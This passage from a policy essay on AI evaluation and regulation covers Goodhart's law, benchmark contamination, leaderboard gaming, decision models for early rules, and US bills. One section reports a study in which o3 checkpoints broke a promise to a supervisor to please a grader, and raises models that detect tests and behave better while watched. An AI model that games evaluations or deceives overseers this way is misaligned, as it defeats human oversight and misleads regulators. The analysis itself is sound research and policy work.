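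Parts of the idea could still work for such models. A developer could commit to running certain tests on the live service after every change to its serving software, restoring the previous version if the scores fell by a set amount, and telling customers. This might have shortened the serving faults, but it would not have helped with the police tip, which did not follow any change to the model.

Change plans seem most useful for narrow products built on general-purpose models. A benefits agency that uses a chatbot to answer questions about claims can define the chatbot's purpose, write a test, and refuse to switch to a new model until it passes. This works only if the developer announces updates and keeps the old version available long enough for the agency to test the new one. The agency would probably need to require both in its contract.

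### The cost of not checking again

Without repeated evaluation, an approval may apply to a version of the product that people no longer use. If a model gets five major updates in a year, a yearly audit that tests only the current version will examine one of those five versions. If each update has a 10% chance of pushing the rate of some serious failure above the legal limit, and nobody corrects it when that happens, the chance that the system still complies after five updates is only 59%.

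Companies then depend on outsiders to notice problems. Users readily noticed flattery and stray Thai characters because anyone could see them. Applicants would struggle to notice that a hiring tool had become slightly more biased, since each sees only one decision. A company that waits for complaints will therefore tend to fix the most visible problems, which may not be the most harmful.

Tests before release also do not improve unless someone compares their results with what happens later. A developer that learned its test consistently underestimated a failure rate by a factor of five could multiply future results by five and get a useful forecast. If nobody measures the real rate, the developer cannot tell this test from an accurate one and has little reason to pay for a better one. OpenAI could compare its forecasts with later conversations because it holds the records, but a regulator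 would need those records or a legal right to have someone check them.

Regulators also lose the chance to evaluate their own rules. The EU's decision to exempt older high-risk systems will create two groups of similar products in late 2027, one that has to meet the new requirements and one that mostly does not. Comparing their failure rates would give better evidence than anyone has now about whether the rules reduce harm, although the newer systems will differ in other ways too. The exemption also covers monitoring and incident reports, so regulators would have to collect most of the data on the older group themselves.

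## Whether a measure stays useful once it becomes a legal target

One objection to measurable targets is that a good measure of safety could stop being useful once a regulator writes it into law. Companies that need a certain score will work on the score, and raising a score is often cheaper than making a system safer.

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once governments use them for control. Most people know Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

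*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways a measure can become less useful once it is a target. Selecting for high scores also selects for errors that happen to raise the score. Extreme scores may lie outside the range in which the score was a good guide to what it was supposed to measure. A regulator's own intervention can change the score without changing what it was supposed to measure. People with other aims can also game the measure. For a legal safety test, chance errors and gaming probably matter most, and gaming does much more damage.

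### Luck and gaming

Suppose a test gives each AI system a score $M = G + \varepsilon$, where $G$ is the system's true safety and $\varepsilon$ is random error. The two are independent, and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The average true safety of systems with a score of $m$ is then

$$E[G \mid M = m] = m \times \frac{\text{Var}(G)}{\text{Var}(G) + \text{Var}(\varepsilon)} = \frac{m}{2}$$

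If a regulator chooses systems that score 2 above the mean, their actual safety will average only 1 above the mean. The rest of the difference is luck, and about 8% of the chosen systems will be less safe than the average system.

The target is still useful, because systems with higher scores are safer on average and a regulator who knows how noisy the test is can correct for luck. Averaging four independent tests would also help, because systems with an average score of 2 would then be 1.6 safer.

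Now suppose every developer also raises its system's score by 1 without making the system any safer, perhaps by training it on questions similar to those in the test. Systems that score 2 are now only 0.5 safer than average, and 24% of them are less safe than the average system. If developers raise scores by 2 in this way, an average system would score 2.

Testing the systems again would reveal how much of a score came from luck, but not how much came from gaming. Without gaming, systems that scored 2 the first time would average 1 on a second test. If gaming added a point to every score, systems that scored 2 would average 1.5 on the second test, even though they would be less safe than those that scored 2 without gaming. A regulator who knew how much effort each developer had put into raising its score could subtract the effect, but developers have no reason to disclose this.

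### Why a very strict cut-off can backfire

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that the damage from targeting a measure depends on how common very large errors are, where an error is the gap between the measure and the goal. If errors follow a bell curve, the correlation between score and goal weakens extremely slowly as the group narrows to higher scorers. If very large errors are common enough, a higher score among the top scorers can even correspond to a worse result.

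How selective a regulator can safely be depends heavily on how the score's errors are distributed. Suppose the score and the goal have a correlation of 0.99 across all systems. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's approximations, if the errors follow a bell curve, the regulator could choose only the top one in 50 billion systems and still be fine. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values are much more common, choosing fewer than the top 14% could be counterproductive.

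If systems can cheat on a test, a legal minimum that most decent systems can reach is safer than a contest for the highest score. Suppose 1,000 systems take a test, and the only ten dangerous ones get the highest scores because they have memorised the answers. If the regulator approves the top 500, 2% of the approved systems are dangerous, but if it approves only the top ten, all of them are.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives an example in which the measure's error tends to be larger where the true goal's value is lower, so the highest scores coincide with the worst results. This could easily happen with AI, since developers of unsafe systems have the most to gain from gaming a test.

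### Test results that feed back into training

In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (summer 2026), Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco argued that AI makes Goodhart's problem worse. In their view, teachers who teach to the test have to understand it and change their lessons, but AI benchmark results become part of what training rewards, so a model can adapt to a test without anyone working out how.

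Gasser and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust while the cars were driven on the road, and the scandal became public in 2015. An AI developer could cheat in the same way, but Gasser and colleagues are more worried that a model could learn to do so without being told to.

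A regulator's test affects training only if the developer trains on it or uses the results to choose between versions of a model. Developers do both, sometimes by accident. Gasser and colleagues note that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 disclosed that the training data included parts of several standard benchmarks, and that Meta's report on Llama 2 identified similar contamination.

Leaked questions also weaken the $3/n$ rule. If a share $q$ of the questions has leaked and the model has memorised the answers, only the other questions provide evidence, so a clean record supports a limit of

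$$p \approx \frac{3}{n(1-q)}$$

Passing all 30,000 questions shows that a system's failure rate is below one in 10,000 if none of the questions have leaked. If 90% have leaked, it shows only that the rate is below one in 1,000.

### Choosing the best of 27 scores

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where users ask two anonymous models the same question and vote for the better answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

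If all the versions are equally good, the best score will still be too high on average, by

$$\text{expected overstatement} = \sigma \times a_N$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the error in each score, and $a_N$ is about 1.5 for ten versions, 2.0 for 27 and 2.2 for 50. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice and got scores of 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points. Chance easily explains the gap, but four other models ranked between the two copies. A margin of 20 points implies a $\sigma$ of about 10, so the best of 27 identical models would appear about 20 points better than it was.

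LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain at only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it disappears as new users vote. Both estimates are plausible, because $\sigma$ shrinks as votes accumulate. *The Leaderboard Illusion* also mentions much larger gains, but these come from a simulation, and the paper describes them inconsistently, as 100 points from ten versions in one place and 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena says the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread between versions. Neither side is neutral, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and many of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes on it.

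Training on the leaderboard's data may be a bigger problem. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of this data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test that resembles the leaderboard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. LMArena objects that an AI model judges the answers on ArenaHard, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

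Companies can also submit a different model from the one they release. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the leaderboard's rules as of April 2026, still allows several private versions, but the winning version's score stays preliminary until that version has received enough votes after its release. A company that offers a model on the site before its public release must also confirm in writing that the released model is identical. A regulator would need similar rules, with penalties for breaking them.

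### Models that learn what graders want

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, provide better evidence for the worry that models adapt by themselves. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run. In this kind of training, an automated grader scores a model's output and the model learns to get higher scores. The versions had no safety training. The method had three steps:

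1. Write thousands of fake documents, such as memos and news articles, which state that the grader rewards one kind of behaviour and that another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite.
2. Train one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents that swap the two preferences.
3. Give both copies the same task, and measure how far their behaviour follows the grader's supposed preference.

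Swapping the preferences matters because a model told only what the grader prefers might infer that users prefer the same thing and change its behaviour to suit the users.

In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Stage of training | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
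|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was therefore much more honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though, according to the documents in that case, OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. Later versions also followed the grader's preferences on coding style more often overall, while their choices between other authorities changed much less.

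A model like this could do well on a safety test without having been trained on the questions. It would only need information about what the test rewards, which a published legal standard might provide. If it could also detect when it was being tested, it might behave more safely during tests than in ordinary use, just as Volkswagen's diesel cars polluted less during emissions tests than on the road. This could happen even if nobody at the AI company had decided to cheat.

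The study covered one training run of one model family, and most of the tasks were short. The version of o3 that OpenAI released also had safety training, so the study doesn't show that customers got a model that behaves this way. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times to get reliable results, so a low reading on another model could reflect poor documents. The method may also be subject to Goodhart's law. A LessWrong commenter on *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* asked whether the method works partly because no developer uses it in training yet.

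### Reviews, multiple measures and expiry dates

Gasser and colleagues propose three remedies. First, oversight bodies should regularly check whether their measures still track the risks they were meant to. Warning signs include scores that suddenly reach the maximum, leading systems that all score about the same, and benchmark gains that do not show up in real use. Several evaluators with different incentives should take part. This matters because, as *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) points out, the companies that sell AI also help design and promote its evaluations.

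Their second remedy is to use several measures that constrain one another, without combining them into one score. In the earlier example of a chatbot that refused 84% of unsafe requests and 16% of safe ones, the developer could raise the first figure to 98% just by making the chatbot more cautious, but it would then refuse half of all safe requests. If the law limited both figures, the developer would have to make the chatbot better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones.

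Adding more measures also makes a good system more likely to fail by chance. If it has a 5% chance of failing each of five independent tests, it has a 23% chance of failing at least one. Multiple measures offer little protection against a model that has learned to produce whatever graders reward, since it may score well on all of the measures at once.

The third remedy is an expiry date for every major evaluation framework, after which it lapses unless someone shows that it still works. This would force regulators to notice when a test had become uninformative, which can happen without any gaming, as it did with Anthropic's quick biology tests. But the replacement could arrive late, as the AI Act's technical standards have, and leave the law without a target. Regulators could reduce this risk by running the old and new tests side by side for a year, which would also let them compare scores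 across the change.

### Tests that are harder to game

A regulator can publish a standard without publishing the test questions. Driving examiners tell learners what they must be able to do, but they don't have to reveal the route. If the regulator draws a new random sample of questions for each test, a developer gains nothing by memorising the questions from the previous one.

A regulator will find it hard to keep its test questions secret when the developer runs the model on its own servers, because every question passes through them. Singh and colleagues note that companies that serve their own models to Chatbot Arena can collect all the prompts those models receive. The regulator would have to use each question only once per developer or run the model on the regulator's own computers.

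New questions also don't prevent a developer from adapting to a test's style. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models can overfit to the formats and subjects popular on Chatbot Arena, even though its users constantly write new prompts. Outsiders also cannot check secret tests for mistakes, though publishing the questions after they expire would solve much of this problem.

Regulators can also test at random times through ordinary customer accounts. If a company gave customers a worse model for 10% of requests, 29 random requests would have a 95% chance of reaching it at least once. Regulators would still have to recognise the worse model from its answers, which may take many more requests.

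Outcomes such as recorded injuries are harder to fake than test scores, especially if hospitals keep the records. But companies that report their own injury counts can meet a target by reporting fewer injuries. Injury records also help little with harms that are rare or hard to trace to an AI system.

### What happened with cars

Car testing suggests that gaming usually reduces a target's benefit without eliminating it. In 2012, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US body funded by insurers, began testing crashes in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits an obstacle. Manufacturers strengthened that corner. In 2016, the institute tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings on the driver's side, and only one did well enough for a good rating. The manufacturers had clearly designed for the test, but drivers were still better protected. The institute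 later began rating the passenger side too.

Emissions rules achieved less than they appeared to. Official carbon dioxide emissions from new European cars fell from about 170 grams per kilometre in 2001 to 120 in 2015. The International Council on Clean Transportation, which had commissioned the road tests that exposed Volkswagen, estimated that real emissions were 9% above the official figure in 2001 and 42% above it in 2015. By that estimate, real emissions fell from about 185 grams to 170, so about 70% of the official improvement did not occur in real driving. The EU has since kept its numerical limits for pollutants such as nitrogen oxides but added road tests, which make the limits harder to game.

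Making a safety test a legal target may work less well for AI than it did for cars. A stronger frame gives some protection in crashes that nobody tested, but a model that has memorised the right answers to a safety test may be no safer on other questions.

### How would anyone know that a procedure works?

Gasser and colleagues would rather specify procedures than fixed numbers. For a platform that maximises user engagement, they suggest regular reviews in which engineers, independent researchers and affected users ask who is being harmed and what would count as evidence of failure. Participants could notice a harm that no existing metric covers, which is an advantage over a fixed target.

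But companies can game a procedure too. A company could hold every required meeting and keep thorough minutes, but invite only mild critics. Reviewers also need other evidence about a risk to check whether a metric still tracks it, and someone has to measure that evidence. Bennear's evidence that compulsory planning works, for instance, came from factories' figures on toxic releases.

Gasser and colleagues cite the FDA's change control plans for medical devices as an example of a procedure that revises itself, but even these plans rely on scores fixed in advance.

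Regulators could test a review procedure by mixing systems with known defects into the ones that reviewers examine. If reviewers find 12 of 20 such systems, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 36% to 81%. The estimate is imprecise, but a test of this size would be enough to expose a procedure that finds almost nothing.

Højmark and colleagues checked their own method in a similar way. They trained models to please a known authority and tested whether the method identified that authority. It usually did, but on three of four tests the model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly. Planted flaws are limited to those somebody has already thought of, and regulators would have to keep inventing new ones because reviewers would learn to recognise the old ones.

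## Whether to regulate before the risk can be measured

Legislators will probably have to decide what to do about the most serious AI risks before anyone has a good test for them. Both supporters and opponents of regulation cite the lack of measurement. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other advocacy groups (ARI, 2026) complained that neither lawmakers nor the public have meaningful insight into what the leading models can do, and asked for binding standards. An opponent of new rules could accept the complaint and reply that Congress would therefore be legislating without knowing what it was regulating.

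AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a similar problem for technology in general. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows what to change. By the time people know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

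### The case for waiting

A rule based on little evidence can outlast the reasons for it. In 1958 the US Congress passed the Delaney clause, which banned any amount of a food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. As chemists learned to detect smaller traces, the ban came to cover amounts too small to matter. Congress did not exempt pesticide residues until 1996. In January 2025 the FDA applied the same clause to withdraw its approval of the dye Red No. 3, although it said that the way the dye causes cancer in male rats does not occur in humans.

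AI rules already show some of these problems. Three states copied their compute threshold from a federal order that President Trump had revoked. Under the EU's list of uses, about a quarter of the German start-ups that appliedAI could classify counted as high-risk, although nobody had examined how dangerous their products were. Consultants who earn a living from a rule and large companies that have already paid to comply with it have reasons to defend it.

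Measurement is also improving. Outside evaluators had far more time and access at Anthropic in 2026 than a year earlier. A legislature that waited a year might write a much better rule. But the EU amended its AI Act in July 2026, weeks before the high-risk rules were due to apply, so AI laws may be easier to correct than the Delaney clause was.

### The case for acting

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a high standard of evidence favours the companies that hold the evidence. Developers choose what to study and what to publish. Researchers also find it easier to document harms that are simple to measure or have happened before than harms that are diffuse or new. If legislators demand proof before they regulate, a company can put off regulation by not looking for problems. The paper compares this with the tobacco industry in the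 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s, which called for better evidence to delay action.

They conclude that the first rules should produce evidence, and list 15 goals for such rules, including a register of models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They reviewed seven governments, including those of the EU, China and the United States, and found that all could do much more to meet these goals.

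The tobacco comparison supports only part of the argument. The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men, so the industry was disputing existing evidence. For AI-assisted biological weapons, the largest public laboratory trial was inconclusive, and nobody has yet obtained a clear result that a company could hide. The comparison works better for usage records. OpenAI could check its forecasts against real conversations because it had the records, and no law requires other companies to do the same.

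*Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, published in *Science* by 20 researchers (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025), takes a position between the two sides. It calls for evidence to guide AI policy and for policy to speed up the production of evidence. Governments could encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, and protect outside researchers who look for flaws.

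The two sides also disagree about what counts as evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) accepts modelling, simulations and adversarial tests alongside observed harm. This seems right, because if only observed harm counted, regulators could not justify a rule against a catastrophe until one had happened.

Some developers reached a similar position for practical reasons. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) explains that Anthropic and other safety advocates focused on transparency, data collection and keeping options open, partly because nobody knew what form AI's effects would take. By June 2026, Amodei thought these measures were no longer enough.

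### What acting and waiting cost

Suppose a legislature is considering a rule that would cost companies \$1 billion over ten years. If the risk is high, AI systems will do \$20 billion of harm in that time without the rule and half as much with it. If the risk is low, they will do no harm either way. The total costs, all invented, are:

| | Risk is high | Risk is low |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | \$11 billion | \$1 billion |
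| Wait | \$20 billion | \$0 |

If $p$ is the probability that the risk is high, acting costs $11p + (1-p)$ billion dollars on average and waiting costs $20p$. Acting is cheaper when

$$1 + 10p < 20p \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > 10\%$$

More generally, acting is cheaper when $p > C/(eH)$, where $C$ is the cost of the rule, $H$ is the harm without it and $e$ is the share of the harm that the rule prevents. The legislature needs only enough evidence to tell whether $p$ is above 10%, not a precise value. But $e$ may be as hard to measure as $p$. If the rule prevented 5% of the harm instead of half, acting would never be cheaper, even if the risk were certain to be high. People who are very worried about AI can therefore still reasonably oppose a particular rule.

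The answer changes if someone will learn more. Assume the harm and the cost of the rule are spread evenly over the ten years, and that after one year everyone finds out whether the risk is high. A legislature that waits then pays nothing if the risk is low. If the risk is high, it suffers \$2 billion of harm in the first year, and then \$9.9 billion for nine years of the rule and the remaining harm. Waiting costs $11.9p$ on average, so acting now with a permanent rule is cheaper only if $p$ is above 53%. The same method gives the other figures in this table:

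| What the legislature can expect | Acting now is cheaper if $p$ is above |
|---|---|
| Nobody learns anything | 10% |
| Everyone learns the truth after a year, and the rule is permanent | 53% |
| Everyone learns the truth after a year, and the legislature can repeal the rule | 10% |
| People learn the truth only if there is a rule, and the legislature can repeal it | 1.1% |
| Everyone learns the truth after a year and the rule is permanent, but high risk includes a 1% chance of a \$1 trillion disaster in the first year, which the rule would halve | 14% |

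Waiting for better evidence thus makes sense for a permanent rule but makes little sense for one that the legislature can easily repeal. If only the rule itself will produce that evidence, as Casper and colleagues expect, even a small chance of high risk justifies acting. Someone who puts $p$ at 5% and someone who puts it at 60% would disagree about a permanent rule, but both should support a temporary one that reveals whether the risk is high.

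Real reporting rules produce much less information. Suppose a year of reports has only a 20% chance of showing whether the risk is high. If the rule stays in force unless the reports show that the risk is low, acting early is better only when $p$ is above about 8%. That threshold falls to about 4% if the rule instead expires unless the reports show that the risk is high. An expiry date therefore makes an early rule easier to justify when $p$ is small, although the rule might expire while the risk is high.

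The disaster lowers the figure from 53% to 14% because what people learn afterwards cannot undo it. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that avoiding an irreversible choice has extra value when better information is coming. This is an argument against a permanent law, but also against publishing the weights of a model that might be dangerous, because a developer cannot recall the copies, whereas a legislature can repeal a law.

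### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were before the US Congress in early December. None is law, but each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three bills. Independent organisations would evaluate developers, but the bill would set no binding federal safety standards. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original version from July, which tied a developer's duties to its size and would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Like the other two, the revised bill leaves stronger state laws in force. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), which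 the libertarian Cato Institute published about an earlier Senate framework, Londono objects that such a patchwork is costly and confusing. But if the states collected the same data, researchers could compare the results of their different rules.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) argues that Congress failed by leaving social media companies to regulate themselves and should not repeat the mistake with AI.

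The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards. The government could also limit how fast a company's models improve or the inputs to their development, and require meaningful human oversight of AI research. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. Congress could use those months to gather information if it brought the reporting duties forward.

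When tests are inconclusive, whether a model can be blocked may depend on who has the burden of proof. Suppose 2% of new frontier models are dangerous, and a test flags 80% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the rest. A flagged model then has a 14% chance of being dangerous, which is enough to justify acting given the costs in the first table. But a government that had to show that a model was more likely than not to be dangerous could not block a flagged model on this evidence. A licensing agency could refuse approval until the developer provided better evidence, but about six of every seven models it held back would be harmless.

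The emergency power in the SAFE AI Act appears to put the burden on the government. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes it as a targeted power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* (Bureau of AI) objects that such proposals assume someone can recognise an imminent catastrophe.

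### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei's November plan goes beyond the embedded evaluators and audits that Anthropic already supported. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes its main terms. The government could block the training, internal use or release of a frontier model if the risk to the public was unacceptable, but it would have to follow a defined procedure. A model with significantly greater capabilities could not help improve future models for an initial 60 to 90 days. The government could also block models that crossed capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which the essay calls "both infeasible and undesirable".

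The powers in the bills and in Amodei's plan would require a regulator to measure very different things:

| Power | What the regulator must measure | Can anyone measure it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Audit a developer (FRONTIER) | Whether the company follows its own plan | Mostly, given enough access |
| Refuse or block a release (all three bills and Amodei) | Whether the model's risk is acceptable | Fairly well for common failures in chat, hardly at all for rare catastrophes |
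| Order an emergency halt (SAFE AI) | Whether the danger is serious and immediate | Sometimes once an incident has begun, seldom before |
| Limit the growth of capabilities (SAFE AI) | How fast the models are improving | Roughly: METR's interval for Anthropic's speed-up ran from 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Limit inputs to development (SAFE AI) | For computing power, the chip-hours spent on research | Yes, from company records |
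| Impose a waiting period (Amodei) | When training ended, whether the model is significantly more capable, and what staff use it for | Yes for the date, mostly for internal use, and only with an agreed definition for "significantly" |
| Block models with inadequate safeguards (Amodei) | The model's dangerous abilities and the strength of its safeguards | Partly: tests can find weak safeguards, but Anthropic could not clearly tell when a model had crossed its own thresholds |

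A regulator could use its powers over conduct and inputs soon, because inspectors can check both against records. Powers that depend on how dangerous a model is would often require judgement. Lifland thinks contested decisions about blocking are unavoidable given the state of risk science, but would still give the government the power to block, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's interest against their own. Lifland also prefers a cap on the computing power used for AI research to Amodei's capability thresholds. Such a cap is easier to measure but, like other compute proxies, doesn't account for efficiency gains that let researchers do more with the same chips.

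The waiting period is promising for a similar reason, since an inspector can count days. But a developer could avoid it by improving its models in small steps. If "significantly" meant 10% better on some index, ten improvements of 9% each would more than double the score without triggering a wait. The regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a waiting period.

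Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 days partly to investors, who want models that keep the company competitive. Lifland estimates that the longer period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the 14-day period by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout. Both figures are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty.

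A delay is more useful if testers have access to the model during it. At the earlier rate of 150 trials a day, 14 days without a failure would show a failure rate below about 0.14%, and 90 days would show one below about 0.02%. The waiting period would then produce evidence, though not much about the risk of a rare catastrophe or about a model that recognises the test.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days absurdly short. He compares AI companies to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who should stop the car instead of slowing down a little. He thinks the companies should stop because the risk can't be measured. The argument is persuasive if the danger is close and stopping does little harm. Amodei disputes that stopping does little harm, because other countries might keep developing AI.

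Many employees of frontier AI companies also think the necessary tools are missing. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 of them asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. That request is easier to justify than a power to block models, because better measurement costs little if the risk turns out to be low.

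### Is this regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes regulation to suit itself instead of the public. Since October 2025, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic of pursuing it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that the company's support for regulation draws this accusation.

Companies can benefit from rules that are too strict for their rivals. If compliance costs \$20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns \$20 billion and 20% for one that earns \$100 million. Amodei's plan spares most start-ups because it covers only frontier developers, but it could still favour companies that keep their models on their own servers. For example, Anthropic could comply with a duty to monitor all use, but a developer that publishes its weights could not.

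Companies can also benefit from rules that are too weak. In October, Anthropic circulated a draft bill that Hashim judged much weaker than the FRONTIER Act (*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could have blocked a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than \$1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Although these thresholds are numerical, nobody can count the victims before the event, so the government would need a forecast that present methods cannot supply.

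OpenAI's proposal from June has a similar weakness. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI specified the override of state laws in much more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors that the rest of its framework depends on. If Congress enacted the override first, companies would be free of state rules before anyone could apply the federal ones.

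The charge fits Amodei's November plan less well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that states should be free to go further in most areas and that obeying an AI safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Both positions could cost Anthropic money. Anthropic's motives are hard to establish, and knowing them would not settle whether the rules were good. But legislators can check who would control the evidence.

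If a developer could privately try several evaluators and publish only the best result, a dangerous model would be more likely to pass, just as it would if the developer could repeat a single test. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic's June framework proposed to prevent this by rating evaluators and assigning them to companies. Under the SAFE AI Act, the government would employ the evaluators, so developers could not choose them, but the evaluators would still depend on the developers for most of the data.
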